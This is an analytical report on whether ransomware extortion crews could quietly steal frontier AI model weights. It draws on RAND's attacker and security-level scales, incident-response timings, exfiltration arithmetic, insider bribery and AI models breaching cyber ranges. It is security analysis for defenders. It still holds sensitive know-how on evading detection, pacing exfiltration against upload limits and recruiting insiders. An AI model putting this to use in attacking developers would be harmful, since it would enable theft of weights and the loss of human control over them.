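# Ransomware tradecraft and the stealth needed to steal AI model weights

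## Model weights, extortion crews and the question between them

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that an intruder can charge for the key. The criminal groups that use it, known as extortion crews, break into organisations and extort payment by encrypting data, threatening to publish it, or both. Their tradecraft (their tools, their pace and how carefully they avoid notice) is better documented than that of most intruders because so many victims have had to call in investigators.

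AI model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, are a newer kind of target. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. People usually picture a state intelligence service stealing weights slowly and unseen. Extortion crews have a reputation for working in nearly the opposite way. They might still be able to steal weights, perhaps for a state client, meaning a government or intelligence service that would commission, buy or receive them. Whether they could depends on what the theft requires and why crews work the way they do.

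### What a thief would be copying

A large language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. They are then stored in ordinary files on a server. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner won't find anything missing.

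The standard account of why a copy of the weights is worth having comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) point out that training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and unpublished techniques, and that the weights are the product of all three. They cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo called the weights a "unique culmination of many different costly prerequisites".

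A thief avoids nearly all of that expense but still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. Nevo and colleagues put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions, and the developer cannot recall it.

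How much data is this? The arithmetic is simple:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

One trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte (TB). Developers choose how many bytes to use per parameter. Two bytes (16 bits) is common for training, and many developers then compress the finished model to eight or four bits per parameter, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

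Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the file sizes of their leading models, so the best comparison is a strong open-weight model, which anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a suitable one for late 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with further training, so K3's published file size is a reasonable estimate for K3.1 Pro.

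K3 uses a four-bit format (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). At half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 TB, but the actual download is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Part of the difference arises because every group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, which adds about a quarter of a bit to each number and brings the total to roughly 1.49 TB. The rest comes from components that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a repackaged version of the model, lists all 249,694 blocks of weights, and about 2,400 of them are not in four-bit form. The formula is therefore accurate to within about a tenth, which is close enough for thinking about theft.

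| Parameters | 4 bits each | 8 bits each | 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB | 5.6 TB |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 5 TB | 10 TB | 20 TB |

K3 divides most of its parameters among 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for any one token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. A thief could not take just those parameters, because the next token may require different ones.

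Kimi also sets a rough limit on what a stolen model is worth, because nobody needs to steal abilities that are free to download. On some tasks, free models are level with closed ones or close behind. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The incentive to steal is strongest for models that a developer has not released at all, or for abilities where closed models lead by a wide margin. It also weakens with time, since a comparable open model may exist by the end of a theft that takes a year.

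### How a crew is organised and what it sells

Many large ransomware crews work like franchises rather than single gangs, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. The core group owns the brand, writes the encrypting software, runs the website where it publishes the files of victims who refuse to pay, and often provides the channel for negotiation. Affiliates, who are closer to freelancers, carry out the break-ins and keep most of the proceeds. In their 2024 indictment of LockBit's alleged developer, US prosecutors described a split of 20% for the developer and 80% for the affiliate. Affiliates can move between brands, and do so when police close one down.

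Initial access brokers work further upstream, gaining access to networks and selling it to other criminals. Their prices are often in the hundreds or low thousands of dollars, a small fraction of a ransom. An affiliate who buys from a broker has to choose among the networks the broker happened to get into that month, which is a sensible way to find some victim but much less useful for targeting a particular company.

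Not every group fits the pattern. Chats leaked from the Conti group in 2022 showed salaried staff with managers, much like a small software firm. But crews all sell victims much the same thing: a key to their own files, a promise not to publish what the crew has copied, or both. Some crews have stopped encrypting files and sell only the promise.

An extortion crew has to announce itself, because a victim who does not know about the theft will not pay for silence. It also has reason to hurry, since each extra day inside the network puts the whole operation at risk and adds little to the ransom. The stolen data does not need to be complete. Half of a personnel archive is embarrassing enough for the victim to pay, whereas a set of weights with pieces missing is at best a damaged model.

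In 2024, an affiliate of the ALPHV ransomware brand broke into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American health care. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, and the people running the brand then shut it down. The affiliate complained on a criminal forum that they had kept all the money, and claimed still to have the data. Buying stolen files from such groups is therefore risky, because whoever takes the payment may not have the files.

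### The defender's vocabulary

Dwell time is the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection. Investigators publish averages every year, and those for ransomware are short. When a victim learns of the intrusion from the ransom note, the crew has chosen the moment of detection. A dwell time of a few days may therefore mean that the defenders were quick, or only that the crew had finished.

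Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a network. Defenders have to distinguish it from the rest of egress, which is all data leaving the network, including legitimate traffic such as backups, video calls and answers to customers. Data-loss prevention controls watch for sensitive data leaving an organisation and block or report it. Many of these products were developed around documents and customer records, which can be recognised by their content. For model weights, the more obvious sign is the large volume of data.

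That suggests a blunter control, the upload limit, which caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. Nevo and colleagues list the file's large size among their working assumptions as an advantage for the defender. K3's 1.56 TB would take about three and a half hours to send over an unrestricted one-gigabit connection, and a cap can make that much longer. Size doesn't protect an AI company's other secrets in this way. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up about research ideas, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) worry most about people, since an employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation.

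### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Arguments about who could steal weights used to founder on words like "sophisticated". Nevo and colleagues replaced them with five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which they worked out in consultation with experts. They interviewed 32 people for the report, among them government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies. Each category describes an operation that is comparable to, or somewhat less capable than, the following:

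| Category | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with good access and far fewer resources |
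| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

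The security levels mirror the OC categories. A system at security level 3 (SL3) "can likely thwart" OC3, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations. The claim for SL5 is more cautious: such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The levels are cumulative, and the report lists benchmark measures for each one as guidance, not as a certification standard. The threat model includes insiders only from SL3, so an organisation at SL2 may follow all ordinary good practice and still have no specific defence against a disgruntled researcher.

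The categories grade operations, and the same group can mount operations of different grades, so the table doesn't show that all crews are OC3 and all states OC4. Nevo and colleagues place capable hacker groups in OC2 when their attacks are untargeted or low in priority, which describes much of what affiliates do with access bought from a broker. A crew would have to make an unusual effort to reach OC3. However, under the OC3 definition, an outside group starts with no access to the target. If a broker ever had a way into an AI developer, the crew that bought it would start with more access than that.

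Money is also a smaller part of the step from OC3 to OC4 than the table suggests. A single ransom of $22 million is more than twice the OC4 budget. A crew would find it harder to get a hundred people to work on one target for a year without a payday, or to get the state resources that Nevo and colleagues have in mind, such as legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. A state client could lend some of these.

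The report dates from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted its attacker definitions word for word in 2026. They renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a new set for research ideas, but kept the thresholds. However, ten people can now get more done than they could in 2024. The definitions say "comparable to" ten professionals, so a crew of four with good AI tools may already qualify, and nobody has recalibrated the scale to estimate how many such crews there are.

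### Ability or habit

Ransomware crews are noisy and hurried in the attacks the public hears about. One explanation is that they can break into a poorly defended company but lack the skill to stay hidden in a well-defended one long enough to take several terabytes. The other is that they have never had a reason to try. Most of their victims are poorly defended, they get paid only after they reveal themselves, and patience earns them nothing extra.

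The feasibility scores that accompany RAND's scale combine an attacker's willingness to attempt something with the ability to do it, so they do not show whether crews are unable to steal weights quietly or simply do not bother. If crews are unable to, a developer can plan for them at SL3 and focus its concern on intelligence services. If they do not bother, the protection comes from how they get paid, and a state client could remove it by offering a large fee for a complete copy, with no ransom note.

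## How an extortion intrusion runs, from entry to ransom note

Most of what outsiders know about how fast extortion attacks unfold comes from security companies that investigate them for clients. *Nowhere, man* (2026), by the British company Sophos, gives the most detailed timings, based on 661 of the company's own cases from November 2024 to October 2025. About 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and 56% from those with 250 or fewer. In 69% of the cases, the victim was already paying Sophos to monitor its network. The sample includes ransomware, data theft, email fraud and other break-ins. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) offers a comparison, summarising investigations from 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

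### Entry and hand-off

Ransomware crews rarely need sophisticated techniques to get in. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to identity failures, such as stolen or guessed passwords, and only 16% to software flaws. Flaws played a larger role among Google's clients. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) found that crews got in through a known or suspected flaw in a third of ransomware cases, usually in a firewall or a VPN (the gateway staff use to connect from outside).

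These studies measure time from the moment the intruder gets in, so they give no typical time for gaining access. In one case that Sadayappan and colleagues describe, a crew tried passwords on a company's VPN, off and on, for nearly a year before one worked. A crew loses little by waiting, because it can work on other victims in the meantime.

Often one group breaks in and another carries out the extortion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 30% of Google's 2025 ransomware cases began with an earlier break-in by someone else, double the share in 2024. The median time between that first entry and the second group having access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

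The 22-second median mostly measures how long it takes to install software. Access brokers used to break in first and look for a buyer afterwards. Many now work directly with a partner, and their first infection installs the partner's tools. The second group therefore has access almost at once, before any of its members has done anything by hand, and can act "on their own timeline", as Mandiant puts it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes one case in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. It also reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations, so the median covers a small minority of cases.

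### The directory and the data

A crew usually starts with access to one person's account or one computer, which is not enough to hold a company to ransom. Most corporate networks rely on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for recording every user and machine and controlling what each can access. Whoever administers it can reach nearly everything connected to it. Sophos found that intruders made their first attempt to compromise Active Directory a median of 3.4 hours after getting in, 70% faster than the year before, though success may come later.

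Once the crew has wider access, it looks for data to steal. Sadayappan and colleagues routinely saw crews take legal, personnel, accounting and business-development files. In one Akira ransomware intrusion, the crew searched for "passport", "i9" (an American employment form) and "cyber insurance". It probably wanted the insurance policy to see how much the victim could pay. Nearly every company has files like these, so a crew can start searching without knowing much about its victim.

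In Sophos' cases, attackers took data out of the network 78.83 hours after the attack began and 1.87 hours before detection. As with dwell time, the short gap before detection may mean that analysts noticed the transfer quickly, or only that the attackers then revealed themselves by encrypting the network.

Some crews are much quicker. In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which analyses more than 750 major incidents, intruders went from entry to theft in 72 minutes. That figure is for the fastest quarter of cases and is down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). American and allied agencies have seen Akira crews steal data just over two hours after entry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Akira Ransomware Haul Surpasses $244M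 in Illicit Proceeds*.

Not every ransomware attack includes data theft. Sophos confirmed theft in 49.77% of its ransomware cases, or 53.92% including possible thefts. Sadayappan and colleagues put confirmed and suspected thefts at 77%. Counting suspected thefts explains only about four points of the difference. The rest is probably due to differences between their clients, since companies that pay for monitoring are more likely to stop an attack before data leaves. Sophos's figure may also be too low, because missing firewall logs left it unsure in many cases.

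### Recovery denial and encryption

Before encrypting anything, many crews try to stop the victim from restoring its files, a tactic Mandiant calls recovery denial. They destroy backups and attack the systems that control logins and virtual servers, which leaves the victim to pay or rebuild. Help Net Security describes one case in which intruders wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage, along with dozens of local backups.

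The attackers want money. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware, 66% of victims with encrypted data restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year. But restoring is slow, and every further day of closure adds to the pressure to pay. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware*, only four of more than 800 clients of the recovery company Fenix24 came close to their recovery targets of 24 to 48 hours.

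Encryption still seems to pay better than theft alone. In the survey, 48% of victims with encrypted data paid. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that only 15% of its clients paid when the crew stole data without encrypting it. The two samples differ, but the gap is wide enough to explain why crews still encrypt data, even though it is the most noticeable part of the attack. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) found encryption in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90%.

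No study here gives a typical time for destroying the backups, but the hour of encryption is well documented. Sophos found that crews launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm on weekdays. Those hours make up 50 of the week's 168, so attacks launched at random times would fall outside them 70% of the time. Crews clearly prefer nights and weekends for encryption. For data theft the figure is 79%, which is much closer to chance.

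### The note and the leak site

Ransomware crews work to get the victim's attention. Sadayappan and colleagues describe one that changed the login screen to announce the attack, and their detection rule for the INC ransomware matches a message about sending the ransom note to a printer. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, compared with 14% across all its investigations. Victims found 41% of the ransomware intrusions themselves and outsiders alerted them to the other 15%, so many crews don't control when they are discovered.

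Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, grouped the messages in 51 leaked negotiations by similarity and found that the talks after the ransom note went through the same stages from victim to victim. In nearly half of the ransomware cases where Sophos confirmed a theft, the stolen data was public within 19.5 days of leaving the network.

### Why the timings disagree

Twenty-two seconds, 72 minutes and 79 hours are all accurate as far as anyone can tell, but they time different things.

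| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds (median) | First group gets in | Second group has access | Mandiant, hand-offs only |
| 72 minutes | Entry | Data theft | Palo Alto Networks, fastest quarter |
| 3.4 hours (median) | Entry | First attempt on Active Directory | Sophos |
| 78.83 hours | Start of attack | Data theft | Sophos, all types of attack |

The 72-minute and 79-hour figures cover nearly the same twelve months and measure the time to the same event. They are compatible because a quarter of intrusions can be very fast while the typical one takes three days. The types of case also differ. A thief who steals a login to a cloud service may reach the data directly, without having to cross an office network.

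Palo Alto Networks attributes the speed-up to AI. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its caseload, a deepfake video, but says such use is nearly impossible to prove in phishing emails. I'd be cautious about treating either company's account as a guide to crews today, since all these cases date from 2025 or earlier.

None of the figures shows how long the copying took. An extortionist has little reason to care, but it is the most important figure for model weights. In 1.87 hours, an unrestricted one-gigabit connection could transfer a little over half of Kimi K3, and a ten-gigabit connection could transfer all of it.

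### Why noise costs a crew little

An extortion crew plans to tell the victim about the theft, so an alarm can hurt it only in the few hours or days before it is ready to do so, and only if somebody acts on the alarm in time. Palo Alto Networks often found evidence of the attack in the victim's logs afterwards, but the evidence was scattered across systems and nobody had put it together during the attack.

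Staying longer to be careful costs a crew money, and the amount can be roughly estimated. According to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without payment, and the average payment was $1,025,278, so an incident is worth about $200,000 on average to the criminals. If the defenders have a 10% chance of finding and evicting the crew on any given day (an invented figure), one more day inside costs the crew about $20,000 in expected ransom. The extra day is worthwhile only if the crew finds something that raises the expected payment by more than that, which it seldom will if it already has the personnel and legal files.

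A crew that loses access to one network can also buy access to another cheaply. *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026) reports that sellers advertised access to a victim for an average of about $671 in 2025.

Two findings suggest that ransomware crews are noisy from habit rather than from lack of skill. Sophos found attackers using the same methods as in earlier years with little or no decline in success, and concluded that nobody had forced them to try harder. There is also some evidence that crews slow down when doing so helps them. Huntress, another security company, saw the average time before a ransomware attack rise from 17 to 20 hours, as crews took more care to avoid detection and spent longer looking for valuable data. But three extra hours in an ordinary company's network is weak evidence that a crew could spend weeks inside an AI developer's.

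### When only one file will do

If a state client offered a crew a fee to steal the weights of one particular model, the crew would no longer earn anything by announcing itself. It could skip the backup destruction, the encryption, the ransom note and the leak site, which would remove much of the noise without requiring any more skill. The noise of a ransomware attack therefore doesn't show how noisy the same crew would be when stealing weights.

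A crew hired to steal model weights also loses an extortion crew's freedom to take whatever data it finds. It has to find one set of files and copy essentially all of it. If defenders remove the crew from the network halfway through, other data such as payroll records can't replace the missing weights. The crew may also be unable to move on to another victim, because only one company might have the model the client wants.

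Speed remains useful for as long as the whole copy can leave before anyone responds. If an upload limit stretches the transfer over days or weeks, the thief has to survive every one of them. With the same chance *p* of detection and eviction each day, the chance of finishing a transfer that takes *n* days is:

chance of finishing = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the risk of detection is 10% a day, a three-day transfer succeeds 73% of the time and a thirty-day transfer only 4% of the time. Cutting the daily risk to 1% would raise the thirty-day figure to about 74%. Real risks vary from day to day, and a thief might get back in after an eviction, but a transfer ten times as long generally needs about a tenth of the daily risk to have the same chance of success.

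Once the copy is complete, an alarm matters much less because the developer cannot get the copy back. The client may still want the theft kept secret.

### From small firms to an AI developer

Manufacturers were the most common victims in Sophos' study, and most of the organisations had 250 employees or fewer. Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) was missing or badly set up in 59% of cases, and the victim had unprotected machines in 29%. A frontier AI developer has thousands of staff and a dedicated security team, so its defences ought to be better.

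Larger organisations in Sophos' survey were more likely to stop an attack before encryption or extortion, but more than half still failed. Of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees, 46% succeeded, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 250. Sadayappan and colleagues see crews moving towards smaller victims, possibly because big companies have become harder to extort, and quote a member of the Basta group making that case in leaked chats.

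Crews still target large companies. Organisations with more than 10,000 employees made up 19.2% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and software services were the most common sector. The median demand on large enterprises has nearly doubled to $2 million, according to *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Pogorelec, 2026).

I think the findings about entry apply best to AI developers. Coveware considers large companies more exposed to targeted attacks on identity, such as a caller who talks the help desk into resetting a password. The 3.4 hours may be a fair guide to an AI developer's office network, but not to the servers that hold the weights if those use a separate login system. The 79 hours could be too low or too high, since a larger network takes longer to search but a crew with a specific target has less to search for. The 1.87 hours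 hardly applies, because it depends so heavily on who is watching.

All of these datasets are also biased, whatever the size of the victim, because they contain only intrusions that somebody discovered. If a crew took one file from a large company and never contacted it, the case may never have reached an investigator, and crews as a whole would look noisier than they are.

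## Reaching the weights inside a defended network

A careful AI developer keeps its weights on systems that the office directory doesn't control, so taking over the directory doesn't give a crew access to them. An employee's laptop or a hijacked VPN account gets a crew into the office network, with its email and payroll records, but most of the work of reaching the weights remains.

### From the office network to a readable copy

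Developers can't keep a frontier model's weights offline, because customers use the model all day. RAND names five settings where developers must protect the weights: training, research, the company's own use, the online service for customers, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A thief needs to steal only the least protected copy. For this reason, and because many other controls depend on this step, RAND's experts considered it critical to gather all copies onto a few monitored systems.

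The main measures in the SL2 and SL3 benchmarks are as follows.

| | SL2 | SL3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices | Central, restricted management on dedicated machines |
| Access | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions | Approval by more than one person, security reviews |
| Interface | None listed | Software that makes the weights hard to copy |
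| Encryption | Encrypted transfers, keys in a management system | None listed |
| Monitoring | Logs of all sensitive actions, tracking of copies | Staff and software looking for anomalies, frequent checks for intruders, decoys |
| Testing | Mandatory outside reviews | An elite outside team with access to design and code |

The restricted interface is probably the biggest change for a thief. Researchers and engineers use the weights constantly but seldom need them as a file. They can send prompts or start training runs through software that returns the results without exposing the weights. A crew that steals a researcher's login then gets only the same limited access. RAND also recommends keeping the code behind the interface small, because every extra feature may contain a mistake. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is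 the vulnerability" (the attack surface is everything an outsider can interact with).

Encryption makes a stolen disk useless and protects files moving between data centres, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Anyone who controls that server, or the system that issues the keys, may be able to get a readable copy. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, first appears in the benchmarks at SL4, and then only "when available". Isolated storage for the weights also starts at SL4, so at SL3 the weights may still have some connection to the rest of the developer's network.

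At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that the attacker has access or skills they did not expect. It therefore asks for two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. It also asks for honeypots, which are decoy systems or files that honest employees have no reason to open. An extortion crew that searches a whole network for words like "passport" is likely to open a decoy eventually, but a thief who already knows where the weights are may never do so.

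### What developers say about their own protection

Outsiders can't easily grade the leading developers against these benchmarks, because the developers mostly publish aims and summaries.

Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it has been unusually specific about which attackers the standard is meant to stop. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the standard should protect against criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, along with state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The policy excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, sophisticated insiders, and roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack. The attackers it covers are close to OC3, so Anthropic is claiming something like SL3. A crew working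 for a state client could be covered or excluded, depending on how much help the client gave it.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google could therefore follow the framework and still keep a model that is dangerous as a hacking tool behind defences that RAND does not expect to stop a determined crew. Google's actual security may well exceed this minimum.

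Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber capability. It had therefore scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. The extra testing is a reassuring sign of effort, but outsiders would need the results to know how much it achieved.

All of these commitments are voluntary. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care. They concluded that competition between developers and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about self-regulation, and they expect security to stay uneven under it. A crew could look for the weakest developer unless it had an order for a particular model.

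### How experts rate each step

RAND identifies 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and scores each one's chance of success for every attacker category. Scores run from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Several of the vectors involve zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 |
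|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 5 | 5 |
| Widening stolen access | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using single zero-days | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 3 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 |

Across the full list, OC3 and OC4 score the same on 14 vectors. OC3 scores one point lower on 18 and two points lower on six. Three of those six are in the table. The other three are getting past a building's access controls, getting an agent hired, and pressuring the organisation itself. Several of the six depend on things a state can accumulate over years, such as a stock of unknown flaws or a position inside a telephone network.

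The gap on less secure copies is more surprising. Both attackers face the same average company, so both have the same chance that a forgotten copy exists. The two-point difference must come from how well they can find and use it, or from how willing they are to spend the time. A long search may be the harder part for a crew used to taking whatever it finds first.

The scores came from the same experts who helped with the categories. They made initial estimates, responded to the draft scores, and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the scores are not true averages, and RAND describes each one as a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND rejected claims that an attack was infeasible if there were known cases of it.

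Opinions were fairly consistent on ordinary hacking and on less capable attackers, but varied a lot on zero-days at scale, physical intrusion and the recruitment of staff. The two fives for social engineering are therefore more reliable than the two fours for bribery.

The scores are for a target with only SL1 security, which RAND describes as an average technology company with widely available protections. If an attack is about defeating a particular defence, the target is assumed to have it. This low baseline makes the fives hard to interpret, because any chance of success above 80% earns a five. A crew at 82% and an intelligence service at 99% get the same score, but against a developer at SL3, the crew's chance might fall sharply while the intelligence service's barely changed.

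Each score also describes the most capable attacker in its category. OC3 includes crews, terrorists and disgruntled employees, so its most capable attacker may be a crew for one vector and an employee for another, and no single group necessarily matches the whole column. The scores for the upper categories may be too low, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

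A vector counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if defenders notice it or it doesn't lead to a complete theft.

### Five steps in a row

A theft needs several successes, and the chance of getting all of them is lower than the chance of getting any one. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds of the next, the probabilities multiply:

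chance of reaching the weights = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose a crew has to get into the office network, widen its access, cross to the systems that hold the weights, get past the restricted interface and obtain a readable copy. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it succeeds 59% of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds only 17% of the time. Since 90% and 70% are the midpoints of scores 5 and 4, a one-point difference at every step changes the overall chance of success more than threefold. The range covered by each score is also wide, so five steps with a score of 5 could give an overall chance anywhere from 33% to nearly 100%.

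The steps in a real theft are unlikely to be independent. A company that is careless with passwords is probably also careless about stray copies and old accounts. Suppose a crew has a 95% chance of success at each step against the lax half of developers, and a 45% chance against the strict half. The average is still 70% per step, but the average chance of completing all five steps is now 40%, instead of the 17% found by multiplying the averages. The chance is 77% against a lax developer and 2% against a strict one. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. When steps tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying the averages makes theft look harder than it is across the industry, and is a poor guide to the risk at a particular company.

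Retries also raise the odds. A crew that fails with one password can try another, and two independent tries at 70% give a 91% chance of getting past a step. If every step allows two tries, the chance of completing all five rises from 17% to 62%. But a failed attempt may set off an alert, and once the defenders start looking, all the remaining steps become harder. The simple formula leaves out this risk, which matters more for a crew that needs to stay undetected.

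Defenders want the steps to be as independent as possible, which is why SL3 has two layers. If the same administrator account can open both, the developer effectively has only one layer.

### People who are already inside

An employee with access to the weights can skip most of these steps because they already have a working login, know where the files are, and have an ordinary reason to use the systems around them. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about how feasible particular recruitment methods are. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

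RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Copies held outside the developer may be the easiest to leak.

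Crews have some experience of bribing insiders. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer records, and then demanded $20 million. Bribery would probably be harder at an SL3 developer. Many support agents handle customer records as a routine part of their job, but few people would have access to the weights, and they would likely earn far more. Threats might work on staff who would refuse a bribe. RAND gives extortion of staff the same scores as bribery, 4 for both OC3 and OC4.

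In the five-step example, recruiting someone with access to the weights would replace the first three steps with one, leaving three in total. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the crew succeeds 34% of the time, twice the outsider's chance. If copying the weights needs a second person's approval, the crew must also recruit or fool that person, which lowers the chance to 24%. Any employee the crew approaches may also report the attempt.

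A crew that has bribed an insider has both money and access, so it may be more capable than either the outside group or the lone insider that SL3 was designed to counter. SL3 measures such as fewer authorised users, restricted interfaces and a programme for spotting insider threats still help, and they also hinder an outsider who has stolen an employee's identity.

### What AI tools have changed since 2024

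RAND's experts marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and several attacks on AI software. They did not include zero-days. Two years later, that looks like the most important omission, because AI models have become good at finding unknown flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness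 for the model to find.

OpenAI's two newest large models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
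| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These numbers are easiest to interpret against RAND's scale, where even an OC1 amateur has a budget of up to $1,000. Besides running existing tools, the models formed hypotheses, experimented, and built or repaired tools of their own, which Constantin reports AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All the runs were on the same network, so the twelve successes are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat Zero Energy, but weaker evidence about a different network with a separate, restricted store for the weights.

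The results still bear on the gap between OC3 and OC4. OpenAI defines "Critical" partly as the ability to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached that level. If a crew could use such a model freely, the score of 2 for zero-days at scale would be out of date, and one of the six largest gaps would narrow. A better model would help much less with wiretaps and would not get an agent hired.

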